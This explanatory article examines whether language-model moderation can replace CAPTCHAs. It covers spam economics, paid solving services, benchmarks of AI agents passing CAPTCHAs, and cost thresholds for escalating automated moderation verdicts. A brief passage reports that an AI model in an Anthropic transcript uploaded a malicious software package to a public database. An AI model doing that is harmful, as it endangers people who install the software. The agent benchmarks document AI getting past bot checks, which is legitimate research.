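# Automated Content Moderation, CAPTCHAs and Spam

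## CAPTCHAs, moderators and the argument for replacing them with machine review

Spam is unwanted material sent in bulk, usually to earn money or attention. It arrives by email and on almost any website that lets strangers post, including in blog comments, product reviews and forum threads. Sites respond partly with content moderation (deciding which user posts to keep, hide, label or remove) and partly with CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA is an automated test, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, that a site sets before an action such as opening an account. Typically the visitor types a warped word or picks the photographs that show traffic lights. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" and refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

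Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a post and apply a site's rules to it, so some people think sites will soon have no use for CAPTCHAs. The models can also write posts and pass many CAPTCHAs, so others expect more spam than any reviewer can handle.

### Testing the visitor and reading the post

A CAPTCHA is one kind of entry test, a check that a site makes before it accepts a post or an account, regardless of content. Other entry tests include an emailed confirmation link, a joining fee and a written application to the administrator. Content review judges the post itself, and either a person or a machine can do it. Because a CAPTCHA only tests whether a user is human, it admits a worker who pastes advertisements into forums all day and blocks a program that posts accurate bus timetables. Content review makes different errors. It can remove a good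 post, which is a false positive, or keep a bad one, which is a false negative.

Some of the things CAPTCHAs protect contain no content to review. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) begins its list of uses with an online poll. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers which American university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their own university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. Each vote was acceptable on its own, and the trouble was how many there were and who cast them. The same is true of programs that opened thousands of free email accounts a minute or guessed passwords by trying every possibility. Machine review can't do much in these cases, so the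 argument for dropping CAPTCHAs applies at best to places where people publish text.

Some sites have used an entry test and content review together, mostly to save money. Human moderators' time is expensive. The New York Times and The Guardian, which employ professional moderators for reader comments, open only some articles to comment so that the moderators can keep up. An entry test costs the site almost nothing and reduces the number of comments moderators have to read. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise of the device as economic rather than cryptographic. In this account, the task is cheap for a person and expensive for software, and the site imposes that cost on anyone who acts at machine speed.

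As an invented but plausible example, suppose a forum receives 1,000 genuine posts and 20,000 spam messages a day, and a moderator needs thirty seconds to read each. Reading everything would take 175 hours a day. If a CAPTCHA stops 95 per cent of the spam, 2,000 messages remain and reading them takes about 17 hours. The CAPTCHA irritates genuine visitors for a few seconds each, and it may shut out some of them, such as people with poor sight.

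### The argument in premises

The case for dropping the tests starts from that saving. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Sites set CAPTCHAs because paying people to read every submission costs too much.
2. Machines will judge posts as well as trained human moderators do, at almost no cost per post.
3. A site that can afford to read everything has no reason to limit in advance how much arrives.
4. So sites can drop the CAPTCHAs.

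The third step of the argument deserves the most attention, though people who make the argument usually leave it unstated. If r is the review cost, the amount a site pays to have one message reviewed, then a test saves the site r for each spam message it stops. The reasoning so far is sound, because as r falls towards zero the saving falls too, while the irritation to genuine visitors stays the same, and at some point the test is no longer worth having.

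But a test also reduces the amount of spam that reaches the reviewer. Suppose the same forum has an automated reviewer, a program that applies the site's rules to each post, which costs nothing and misses 2 per cent of spam. With the CAPTCHA, 1,000 spam messages reach the reviewer and 20 get through. Without it, 20,000 reach the reviewer and 400 get through, so more than a quarter of what readers see is spam, even though the reviewer is equally accurate in both cases. Human-level review, meaning review that makes no more errors than trained moderators on the same posts and rules, is therefore not enough to justify removing the CAPTCHA. The argument needs either a much lower miss rate than people achieve or a reason to expect spammers to send less once their messages stop paying. Its defenders can reasonably offer the latter, since a spammer earns little if nearly all their messages are blocked.

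### Where the argument comes from

A precursor of the argument appears in the founding paper on CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn and colleagues admitted that nobody could prove that no program can pass a test that people pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly and show that breaking a code would require doing so. Von Ahn and colleagues assumed that some problem in artificial intelligence was hard and required that breaking the test would mean solving that problem. In their definition, a test is a CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if anyone could turn a program that passes with a probability above η into a solution of the hard problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that researchers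 in the field agree a solution would be difficult to find.

They called this a "win-win situation", because either the CAPTCHA holds and sites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. When Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed the distorted-word test then in use at Yahoo about 80 per cent of the time, the inventors of the test called the progress encouraging. They also observed that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised.

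A CAPTCHA can be useful even if programs sometimes pass it, because a site can repeat the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. In principle, repetition can separate people from programs whenever people pass more often, but the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between their pass rates. If people pass nine times in ten and a program eight times in ten, a site that wants to admit 95 per cent of people and turn away 95 per cent of programs needs roughly 130 rounds, more than visitors would tolerate. Repetition stops helping once programs pass as often as people, and according to Rijo, software now passes many of these tests faster than people do. By July 2026, Live Science had published *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (Sun, 2026) for its general readers.

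Under the original bargain of 2003, breaking a CAPTCHA brought a general benefit, such as better machine vision, but did nothing in particular for the site that had lost its defence. The argument for replacement improves on this because, if the machines that defeat the tests can also understand posts, the site itself gains a cheap moderator.

The argument for using language models as moderators had surfaced by the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, which wrote far more fluently than earlier models. On 28 July a participant in an online forum asked how such forums could defend themselves against spam written by language models, given that GPT-3's comments were already hard to identify as spam and other companies would probably offer similar models with fewer restrictions. One reply proposed asking GPT whether each comment was any good and whether a machine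 had written it, then acting on the answers. Another participant saw no great need for new machinery on a site where readers vote comments up and down, since they would bury bad machine-written comments and have no reason to object to good ones. This participant thought product reviews were in more danger.

One participant in the same discussion considered CAPTCHAs fully broken already. Someone replied that this hardly mattered, because a badly paid worker can paste a great many posts an hour. Another reply was that having to pay any human at all makes each spam message cost orders of magnitude more. This last point is the best short defence of entry tests in the exchange. On this argument, a determined spammer will get in, but the test is still worth keeping if it forces the spammer to hire somebody.

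*LLMs for online discussion moderation* describes a concrete version of machine review. A site's host writes a prompt describing the kind of conversation it wants, such as polite or fact-driven. When a commenter clicks "post", the model checks the comment, perhaps along with the conversation so far, and either publishes it or explains what was wrong and suggests another wording. In Vice's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*, a moderator of Reddit's technology forum, which then had over 14 million subscribers, complained that the site's automatic filters barely helped and that the spam had generally done its job by the time they acted. Reviewing comments before publication avoids that delay, provided the model is cheap enough to run on every comment.

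In practice, machine review can be introduced alongside more human review instead of replacing it. *Combating the recent spate of spam posts* describes a forum for people who build scientific software in Python, where the administrators found that Akismet, their spam detection service, was missing a growing number of posts. They began to try a language model as a filter, and it flagged some of the messages that had got through before. In the same announcement, they turned on human approval for topics started by new users.

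A well-known blogger reached a similarly hopeful conclusion by a different argument in a 2023 essay on chatbot propaganda. The blogger argued that famous people already face hordes of strangers who feign friendship and want to argue, and cope by accepting replies only from people they follow or know through others. Small communities work like villages, where people know one another. If these defenses fail, sites can ask for proof of humanity or charge for accounts, or large companies can vouch for accounts with years of ordinary use. A propagandist can pay for one account but not for a separate account for each of thousands of targets, and moderators can easily spot one account that writes to thousands of people. The blogger expected CAPTCHAs to last a while because a spammer might not be able to run a model that beats them at scale.

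Almost nothing in that list depends on reading the post. Payment, identity and reputation all concern the sender, so the essay supports the hope that sites will stay usable, but not the claim that content review will keep them usable. The blogger also worried less that no defence would work than that governments and companies would use bots as an excuse to strip people of their privacy, and expected to start fewer friendships with strangers online.

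### The opposing view and the points in dispute

Critics of the argument reply that attackers can use the same models as moderators. Von Ahn and colleagues noted the connection in 2003, when they explained that they could not build a CAPTCHA out of text because programs that write sensible text and programs that recognise it tend to be about equally good. A model that can moderate a forum can therefore also write posts for it, in any quantity and without repeating itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Language-Generating AI Is a Free Speech Nightmare* warned in the GPT-3 period that flooding a public debate could become frictionless. *Autoregressive Propaganda*, a post whose second half GPT-3 wrote, argued that sites trying to remove such material are on the losing side of an arms race, and suggested either checking real-world identities or accepting that comment sections are cesspools.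 On this view, the end of the CAPTCHA removes one of the few obstacles spammers still face, just as the others are rapidly weakening. Small sites are affected first. In a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Kyle Kingsbury, who helps to run a small site on the Mastodon network, wrote of lacking "the time or emotional energy" to screen out regular machine-written attacks when each mistake may shut out a real person.

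The two sides differ over relative costs, over whether a post's text reveals its purpose, and over whether reading is the only scarce thing.

Let g be the generation cost, what a spammer pays to produce and send one message, and A the account cost, what the spammer pays for one usable account, including getting past the entry test. Let q be the pass probability, the chance that a message gets through content review. A spammer who sends n messages from each account before losing it pays g + A/n per message, and so (g + A/n)/q for each message that readers see. An entry test raises A, while a reviewer lowers q and also lowers n by closing accounts sooner. Better language models lower g, and they may raise or lower q, depending on whether they help the writer or the reviewer more. Defenders of replacement expect q to fall so far that A stops mattering. Their opponents expect g to fall and q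 to hold up, which would leave A as most of what a spammer pays. The prices can be measured, but it is harder to predict whether better machines will favour the reviewer or the spammer as both improve.

A reviewer, however good, has only the post and whatever the site knows about its sender. Lawfare describes a machine-run account that posts recipes or stories about its dog for months, then begins to suggest that Ukraine is to blame for Russian aggression. Each of those posts might come from an ordinary person with a few controversial views, and a site that allows such views has no rule against them. Commercial spam can look almost as ordinary. *The Future of Comments is Lies, I Guess* reproduces a comment that praises a story about a programming interview in fluent and fairly apt terms before its supposed author mentions working for a cryptocurrency blog. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I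 Guess* (Kingsbury, 2025) describes the same tactic in written applications to join a site. An applicant to a site with seven users professed a love of experimental art and unconventional digital spaces, and similar accounts posed elsewhere as a car enthusiast and a green building enthusiast. But a spammer eventually has to ask for something, such as a click, a purchase or a vote, and a reviewer that tracks the account's history may catch the request. How much harm the account has done by then, and whether the request differs from what a sincere user would write, will vary a good deal between a crypto advertisement and a political campaign.

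Finally, even if the reviewer were perfect and free, and every post that got through were good, people would still have to read the posts. The participant in 2020 who had no objection to good machine-written comments was thinking of a few of them, and the web comic xkcd had joked long before about spam bots that learn to be helpful. Some sites have decided that quality is not enough. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which governs a discussion site with a strong interest in AI, requires authors who use a model to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result and, as a rough guide, spend at least one minute on every 50 words. A 1,000-word post would therefore take at least twenty minutes, which also limits how fast anyone can publish. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* similarly calls for a human to improve machine-written text before posting it, unless the author is presenting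 it openly as a sample. The blogger of 2023 thought volume mattered less, because people already ignore nearly everything written for them. One prolific campaigner against vaccines produces more than most of them will ever read, so a million machine imitators would add little to what reaches any one reader. That may be right about readers who choose whom to follow, but a volunteer with a queue of applications has to open each one.

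## What a CAPTCHA costs a spammer, and how often machines now pass

Spammers can pay other people to solve CAPTCHAs for them. Companies have sold this service since the late 2000s, using workers in low-wage countries who type answers all day. A CAPTCHA therefore won't block a spammer who has a little money, but each solution adds a small and fairly predictable sum to the cost of an account. Whether that keeps a spammer away depends on how much the account will earn.

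### The price of a solution

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade as both customers and workers. Every five minutes for several months, they sent the same puzzle to each of eight services. They drew the puzzles from about 7,500 examples from each of 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, a service that many sites share. They also signed up as workers with the job sites behind two of the services, and interviewed the owner of a solving business, whom they call Mr. E. They never used the solutions they bought, and when a job site gave them a puzzle, they paid the same service to solve it, so that one of its regular workers produced the answer.

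Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand solutions, and paying more brought little improvement. The two cheapest services, at $1, were right about 87 per cent of the time, while one that charged $6.50 was right about 80 per cent of the time. The median wait was 14 seconds. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010, as recruiters moved from eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. If a puzzle takes a worker 14 seconds, a thousand take almost four hours, so a worker paid 75 cents per thousand earns less than 20 cents an hour.

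However hard a CAPTCHA is for machines, it therefore costs a spammer no more than paying the cheapest workers for the few seconds they take to solve it. A site can raise that cost by making the puzzle slower for people, as Microsoft did in December 2009 when it began asking visitors to one of its sites to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Within five weeks one service was selling solutions at $4 per thousand, twice its usual rate. Its workers took 39 seconds per puzzle instead of 17 and got fewer than half of the puzzles right. Microsoft had at least doubled the spammer's cost, but it had probably slowed its genuine visitors by a similar factor.

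Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA succeeds when a solution costs more than the attacker can earn from whatever it protects. Their example is a free email account that a spammer opens to advertise medicines. An earlier study had estimated that such spam earned about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand solutions, an account costs a tenth of a cent, so the spammer breaks even after 100 messages and loses money if the provider closes the account sooner. Motoyama and colleagues cautioned against relying on the exact figures, which came from a single study of a different kind of email spam, but the reasoning holds with other numbers. On an obscure blog, where a spam comment earns next to nothing, a CAPTCHA may be enough alone. An email provider needs a second defence that takes effect before the spammer breaks even. Google had started to require a code sent by text message when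 it saw, for example, several sign-ups from one address. The researchers reported that Gmail accounts on the underground market went from about $8 per thousand to being hard to find at any price.

The price also favors efficient spammers. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but between five and ten of them generated three quarters of his traffic. Presumably these were the operations efficient enough to absorb the cost.

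Sixteen years later, the price seems to have changed little. Roundtable's *How to Solve hCaptcha Automatically in 2026* (2026) puts human solving at $1 to $3 per thousand CAPTCHAs. This is weak evidence because Roundtable sells an alternative to CAPTCHAs and gains if they look cheap to beat, but the figure is close to what Motoyama and colleagues paid. At $3 per thousand, the medicine spammer would break even after 300 messages instead of 100.

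Software did little of the CAPTCHA solving for spammers in 2010. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 per cent of one type of puzzle would have to make more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved, and the site could change its puzzle long before then. Mr. E had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time". With CAPTCHAs, unlike in most contests over spam, the attacker has to recognise what the defender invents, and the researchers thought careful sites had largely won against software. They allowed that a technological breakthrough could reverse this. A model that can attempt a new type of puzzle without anyone writing a program for it is that kind of breakthrough, if it passes often and cheaply enough.

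### How often machines pass

Special-purpose programs overtook people at solving CAPTCHAs some time ago. In 2023 Searles and colleagues measured how well people solved the CAPTCHAs then in use and compared the results with published attacks. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), the programs were right 85 to 100 per cent of the time on the types that could be compared, and people 50 to 85 per cent.

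Results vary far more for agents, which are general models that look at a web page and then click, drag and type. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 types of puzzle, and people passed 93.3 per cent while the best agent passed 40 per cent. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) reported 98.8 per cent for people and 5.9 per cent for the best agent. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, passed 90 per cent. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reported 94.1 per cent for people, 71.7 per cent for a small model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles, and between 49 and 69 per cent for three commercial models.

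Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzles. Liu and colleagues set out to design tests that agents would fail, such as counting holes, finding the backmost of several layers or assembling a jigsaw. They kept a puzzle type only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed it less than 30 per cent of the time and people more than 90 per cent, so that model's low score was partly guaranteed. The other five models also scored below 6 per cent, even though the puzzles were not selected against them. However, Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 60 per cent of one jigsaw type. The same researchers found that leading models passed older puzzles 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues used ten kinds of more familiar task, such as copying distorted text and dragging a slider into place, so their 90 per cent is closer to the figures for older puzzles.

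The software that connects the model to the page also affects the pass rate. In the Next-Gen tests, most agents used Browser-Use, which gives the model a screenshot and a list of the things it can click. Zhang and colleagues object that Browser-Use can't handle some puzzles that need fine movements, and cite another benchmark in which every agent that used it scored zero on 6 of 18 types. When Liu and colleagues changed the software but kept the same model, the pass rate went from 0 to 1.5 to 4.4 per cent, still far below the rate for people.

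Even similar puzzles can give very different results. In Bingo, the visitor swaps two tiles to complete a row. Liu and colleagues found that leading models, including GPT-5.2, passed it 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues had models act directly on the screen, with a limit of 15 steps, the newer GPT-5.4 passed their version 20 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 93.5 per cent. Some failures have little to do with the puzzle. The small model in *CaptchaArena* scored 11.4 per cent before training, mainly because it submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts. After training it did well on the kinds of puzzle it had practised, but it passed only 51 per cent of the Open CaptchaWorld set and 20 per cent of Halligan. The Halligan result would matter more to a spammer than the score on practised puzzles, because that collection includes puzzles derived from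 types on real websites.

Song and colleagues put the puzzles on pages full of irrelevant or misleading content, then made the puzzles themselves harder. Finally, they accepted a correct answer only if the agent's recorded clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. The table gives average pass rates in per cent for the five strongest models. The harder versions covered five of the ten puzzle types, and the check on the solving process covered eight.

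| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 79 | 62 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 66 | 24 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 70 | 37 | 26 |
| Grok-4 | 58 | 49 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 26 | 6 | 5 |

Clutter lowered most models' pass rates by a few points, and the check on the process lowered them far more. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 per cent to 24 per cent on the same eight puzzle types, and from 96.5 per cent to zero on one of them, putting scrambled tiles back in order. The individual figures are noisy, though. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5 per cent of the slider puzzles on plain pages and all of them on cluttered ones, which can't be an effect of the clutter.

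All of these models are now some way behind the strongest. Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, reported from an OpenAI engineer's account that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot" in September 2026. The browser game, by the developer Neal Agarwal, parodies CAPTCHAs with levels that include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. That same month Anthropic published a transcript in which one of its models struggled with a single puzzle. According to a description quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, went over the same images again and again, and took so long that the test expired. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) names the model as Mythos 5, which also uploaded a malicious software package to a public database despite its trouble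 with CAPTCHAs.

Schneier, a security specialist, found it hard to know what to believe, but the two reports don't really conflict. A model that finished a game once may have needed many tries, and a live CAPTCHA has a time limit. Slowness had also been a problem for an earlier model, GPT-5. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested it and two other models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which uses a grid of photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 per cent, while GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. A model's pass rate can also vary widely between types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98 per cent of Song and colleagues' slider puzzles and 56 per cent of those that required selecting icons in a set order.

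### What a pass costs a machine

Liu and colleagues treat even a 50 per cent pass rate as a critical failure, because one success is enough to let an agent in. For bulk spam, a more useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash attempted 519 puzzles for $6.50 in total and passed 3.2 per cent, which works out at roughly 40 cents per success. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting cost $3,122 and passed 5.9 per cent, or more than $100 per success. A human solver charges between a tenth and a third of a cent. Even if Gemini 3 Flash had passed every time, each solution would have cost about 1.25 cents, nearly four times the highest human price.

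These puzzles were unusually hard, and hard puzzles take more steps. On ordinary ones, a cheap model may already cost less than human solvers. A model that passes 70% of the time would be cheaper if each attempt cost less than about 0.07 to 0.2 cents, depending on the human price used. The spammer pays the lower of the two prices, so better machines can push the price of solving a CAPTCHA below the cost of human labour, and a puzzle that no machine can solve only brings it back to the human price.

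So even a complete win for CAPTCHA designers would be worth a few tenths of a cent per account.

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs also argue from cost. hCaptcha (2026) accepts that models keep improving and says it drops or changes a type of puzzle as soon as programs start to solve it more often. Motoyama and colleagues described this advantage for defenders, and benchmarks with a fixed set of puzzles don't account for it. The company also reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70 to 90 per cent when a site adopts its paid product, even where the site already had other defences. That is a seller's before-and-after comparison, and some of the attackers may have moved to other sites. The same reduction would leave the invented forum with 2,000 to 6,000 of its 20,000 daily spam messages. Researchers are looking for new types of puzzle too. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* includes several that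 depend on motion, and *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a motion-based CAPTCHA against agents.

### Checks that the visitor doesn't see

Many sites now rely less on puzzle answers than on signals about the visitor, including device and browser, network address, pointer movements, typing rhythm and browsing history. A program combines these signals into a score, and the site lets the visitor through, shows a puzzle or refuses access. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* describes Google's reCAPTCHA v3 as the market leader and says it claims to analyse mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history, among other things. Older versions also relied partly on such signals. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), solved all of that system's image puzzles with a program and found evidence that it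 relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human. hCaptcha says most visitors to sites on its paid plans never see a puzzle.

This approach doesn't delay visitors who look ordinary, and it doesn't depend on finding something machines can't do. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal grants that models recognise traffic lights and fire hydrants well, but argues that they solve the puzzle differently from people and that a site can detect the difference. Agrawal's research comes from Roundtable, which sells a product built on this idea. Song and colleagues have no such product, and their results support the same point, since a check on the solving process hurt the agents most. However, their rules are much simpler than a commercial system's, and nobody had prepared the agents for them.

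It is less clear how well commercial systems detect agents, because most of the published tests come from the sellers. Roundtable reported that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents running in real browsers. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five invisible checks, including the company's own Proof of Human, and finds large differences between them. Because Roundtable also designed the benchmark, the result needs independent confirmation.

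hCaptcha gives its own reason for keeping puzzles. When an attack comes from millions of home internet connections and each makes only a request or two a day, there is little behaviour to score, and the company maintains that only an active puzzle then raises the attacker's costs.

Background scoring also can't show whether an agent's task is abusive, even when it correctly detects the agent. A person may now send one to book a table or fill in a form. In February 2026 hCaptcha thought such use was still minimal but expected it to grow. It lets customers block agents, challenge them or limit what they can do, and it thinks legitimate agents should identify themselves. The checks also catch some honest programs. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, consider what these checks mean for researchers who measure the web. Other proposals replace both puzzles and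 scores with proof from the visitor's device or an anonymous token.

### What the tests cost people

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study took an average of 31 seconds per puzzle. If the forum with 1,000 genuine posts a day required one before each post, its members would together spend more than eight hours a day solving them. For someone who values an hour at $15, 31 seconds are worth about 13 cents, at least forty times what a spammer pays a worker per puzzle. The puzzles can still be worth using at sign-up, because a member needs to pass only once to open an account, while a spammer may need thousands of accounts.

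Real people also fail CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues examined 1,025 puzzles by hand and could not solve 16, seven of which were completely unreadable. In *CaptchaArena*, people passed only 65.5 per cent of the puzzles that ask for all the matching pictures in a grid. That figure comes from two annotators, who were presumably more patient than a customer in a hurry. 爱范儿 compares a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof bin, which has to defeat the cleverest bear and still open for the least capable person. Fewer CAPTCHA designs can both stop machines and admit people as machines improve.

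CAPTCHAs burden disabled people more than others. A blind visitor cannot solve a puzzle that depends on motion or depth, and one that requires precise dragging is hard for anyone with a tremor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may disproportionately affect disabled users and call for more work on alternatives, but the tests that agents fail in their study often require these abilities. Some sites offer a spoken version instead, but a program can choose that version too, so a site is only as well protected as its easiest test. Motoyama and colleagues mention an argument that solving services have a legitimate use as an aid for people with poor sight. They point out that this is a weak legal defence, but it suggests how badly the tests can suit some of the people they are supposed to admit.

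### Where there is no post to review

Software that reads posts can't replace many CAPTCHAs, because they guard things other than posts. At a login page, an attacker tries names and passwords stolen from another site, and each attempt looks like a customer signing in. In a ticket sale, programs buy up the seats before people can. Ticketmaster won a default judgment against RMG Technologies, which sold software for getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, but a moderator reading the orders would have found nothing wrong with them. Scrapers copy a site's pages and post nothing. Someone who opens fifty accounts to claim free trials or new-customer discounts fills in an acceptable form each time. Sites also set CAPTCHAs before checkout to limit payment fraud, and before searches because repeated automated queries cost them money.

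Paid solving already leaned towards account sign-ups in 2010. Motoyama and colleagues spent 82 days as workers on two job sites and recorded almost 54,000 puzzles. Microsoft's were the most common on both sites and made up 43 per cent of the total on one, where Google, Yahoo and AOL were also in the top five. All four companies gave away email accounts. Spam sent from those accounts landed in other people's inboxes, and the company had no message to judge when it decided whether to issue an account.

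Even a forum that reviews every post needs to protect its login page, because a spammer who takes over a long-standing member's account also gains that member's reputation.

CAPTCHAs may still do these jobs badly. A third of a cent is trivial to someone who can make $50 reselling a concert ticket or empty a bank account. In a ticket sale, the delay probably matters more than the fee, since a 14-second wait for a hired solver may be long enough to lose the seat. A machine that answers faster than the worker would remove that protection too.

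## How an automated reviewer judges a post, and at what price and accuracy

If a site has posts to review, the argument for dropping its CAPTCHA depends on how often an automated reviewer misjudges them and how much each judgement costs. Both vary with how the site divides the work, because a language model seldom handles every post alone.

### From post to verdict

When a post arrives, the site first runs checks that cost almost nothing, such as comparing the text with messages it has already removed and the links with lists of known bad addresses. These lists can miss many scam links. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), researchers collected 31,288 links from scam text messages posted on Reddit and looked them up on VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 antivirus engines. No engine had ever analysed 22,344 of the links, and only about a tenth of the total had been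 flagged by at least one engine.

The site can also run a small classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score how much a message resembles spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained several on text messages. Three common designs classified 95 to 96 per cent of messages correctly, but two missed 8 to 10 per cent of the spam. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards, did better.

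A large language model then reads the posts that the cheap checks couldn't settle, along with the site's rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. They gave models the Bluesky policy in stages. With only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding details of where each violation begins and which exceptions apply cut the number of flags roughly in half. Showing the models past decisions instead of rules worked about as well for the best model, but nearly tripled its cost. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that moderators also deliberate, hear appeals and interpret what a community values, and that a prompt containing the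 rules replaces none of this.

The model returns a label and a measure of confidence. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model must answer with a single digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the rule is inconclusive. The site can ask the model to state its confidence, or look at the probability the model gave to each digit. Neither measure is reliable alone, and asking the model to reason step by step made it overconfident. So the researchers trained a second, much simpler program that uses all these signals to estimate the chance that the model's verdict is right.

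If that chance is too low, the site escalates the case to a stronger model or a person. The digit helps the site decide which person, since an experienced moderator can look into missing evidence but an unclear rule has to go back to whoever writes the rules. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of this kind of system, recommends automating easy cases and using the model on hard ones to give reasons that help a human decide.

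### Setting the thresholds

Suppose the reviewer estimates that a post has probability p of being spam. Keeping the post has an expected loss of p times the loss from a false negative, and removing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false positive. If we assume for simplicity that human moderators are always right, the only loss from a human check is the value of the moderator's time. The site should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

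Suppose removing a good post costs $1 in lost goodwill, leaving a spam post up costs 25 cents, and a check takes 30 seconds at $20 an hour, or about 17 cents. The site should then keep posts whose probability of being spam is below 67 per cent, remove those above 83 per cent and escalate the rest. If a check cost more than 20 cents, the site should never escalate, because deciding without one would cost less on average even for the most doubtful post.

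Bachar and colleagues set their threshold by a similar calculation. Let c_mis be the cost of an undetected error and c_rev the cost of a human review. Let M be the number of wrong verdicts the site accepts, K the number of wrong verdicts it escalates, and U the number of correct verdicts it escalates unnecessarily. The expected cost is

C = c_mis × M + (c_rev − c_mis) × K + c_rev × U.

The researchers estimated the cost of a wrong verdict (c_mis) from the customers a business would lose through errors, and set the cost of a human review (c_rev) at about 0.64 of that. They then tried a range of thresholds on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reviewed English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The expected cost fell from $122 under the best existing method to $77, and the number of escalations fell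 from 315 to 227. Accepting every verdict cost $127.

The $77 understates what a site would pay, because the formula subtracts the avoided loss whenever a person catches an error but never counts that loss as a cost. The test contained 150 errors. Accepting them all would cost $127, or about 85 cents each, while a review costs about 54 cents. At these prices, the published totals imply that both methods caught slightly more than 100 of the errors, and that the new one saved money by sending reviewers about 90 fewer correct verdicts. That is an improvement, but its 227 reviews cost $123 and the 48 or so errors it missed cost another $41. The total of $164 is more than the $127 cost of accepting every verdict. Fewer than half of the escalated verdicts were wrong, and a review pays for itself at these prices only if the chance of an error is above 64 per cent. Escalation saves money when an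 error costs several times as much as a review, which is more plausible for a death threat than for an advertisement.

Some sites may prefer to cap the rate of false positives instead of putting a price on them. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show how to do this for spam and phishing emails. They had a model score 2,000 emails known to be good. For each new email they computed (1 + k)/(2,000 + 1), where k is the number of good emails that scored at least as suspicious. Emails above 10 per cent go straight through. An analyst reads those between 1 and 10 per cent, and a specialist reads those between 0.5 and 1 per cent. The system blocks those at or below 0.5 per cent, but staff can undo the block. If new good mail resembles the 2,000 examples, the system will block at most 0.5 per cent of it on average.

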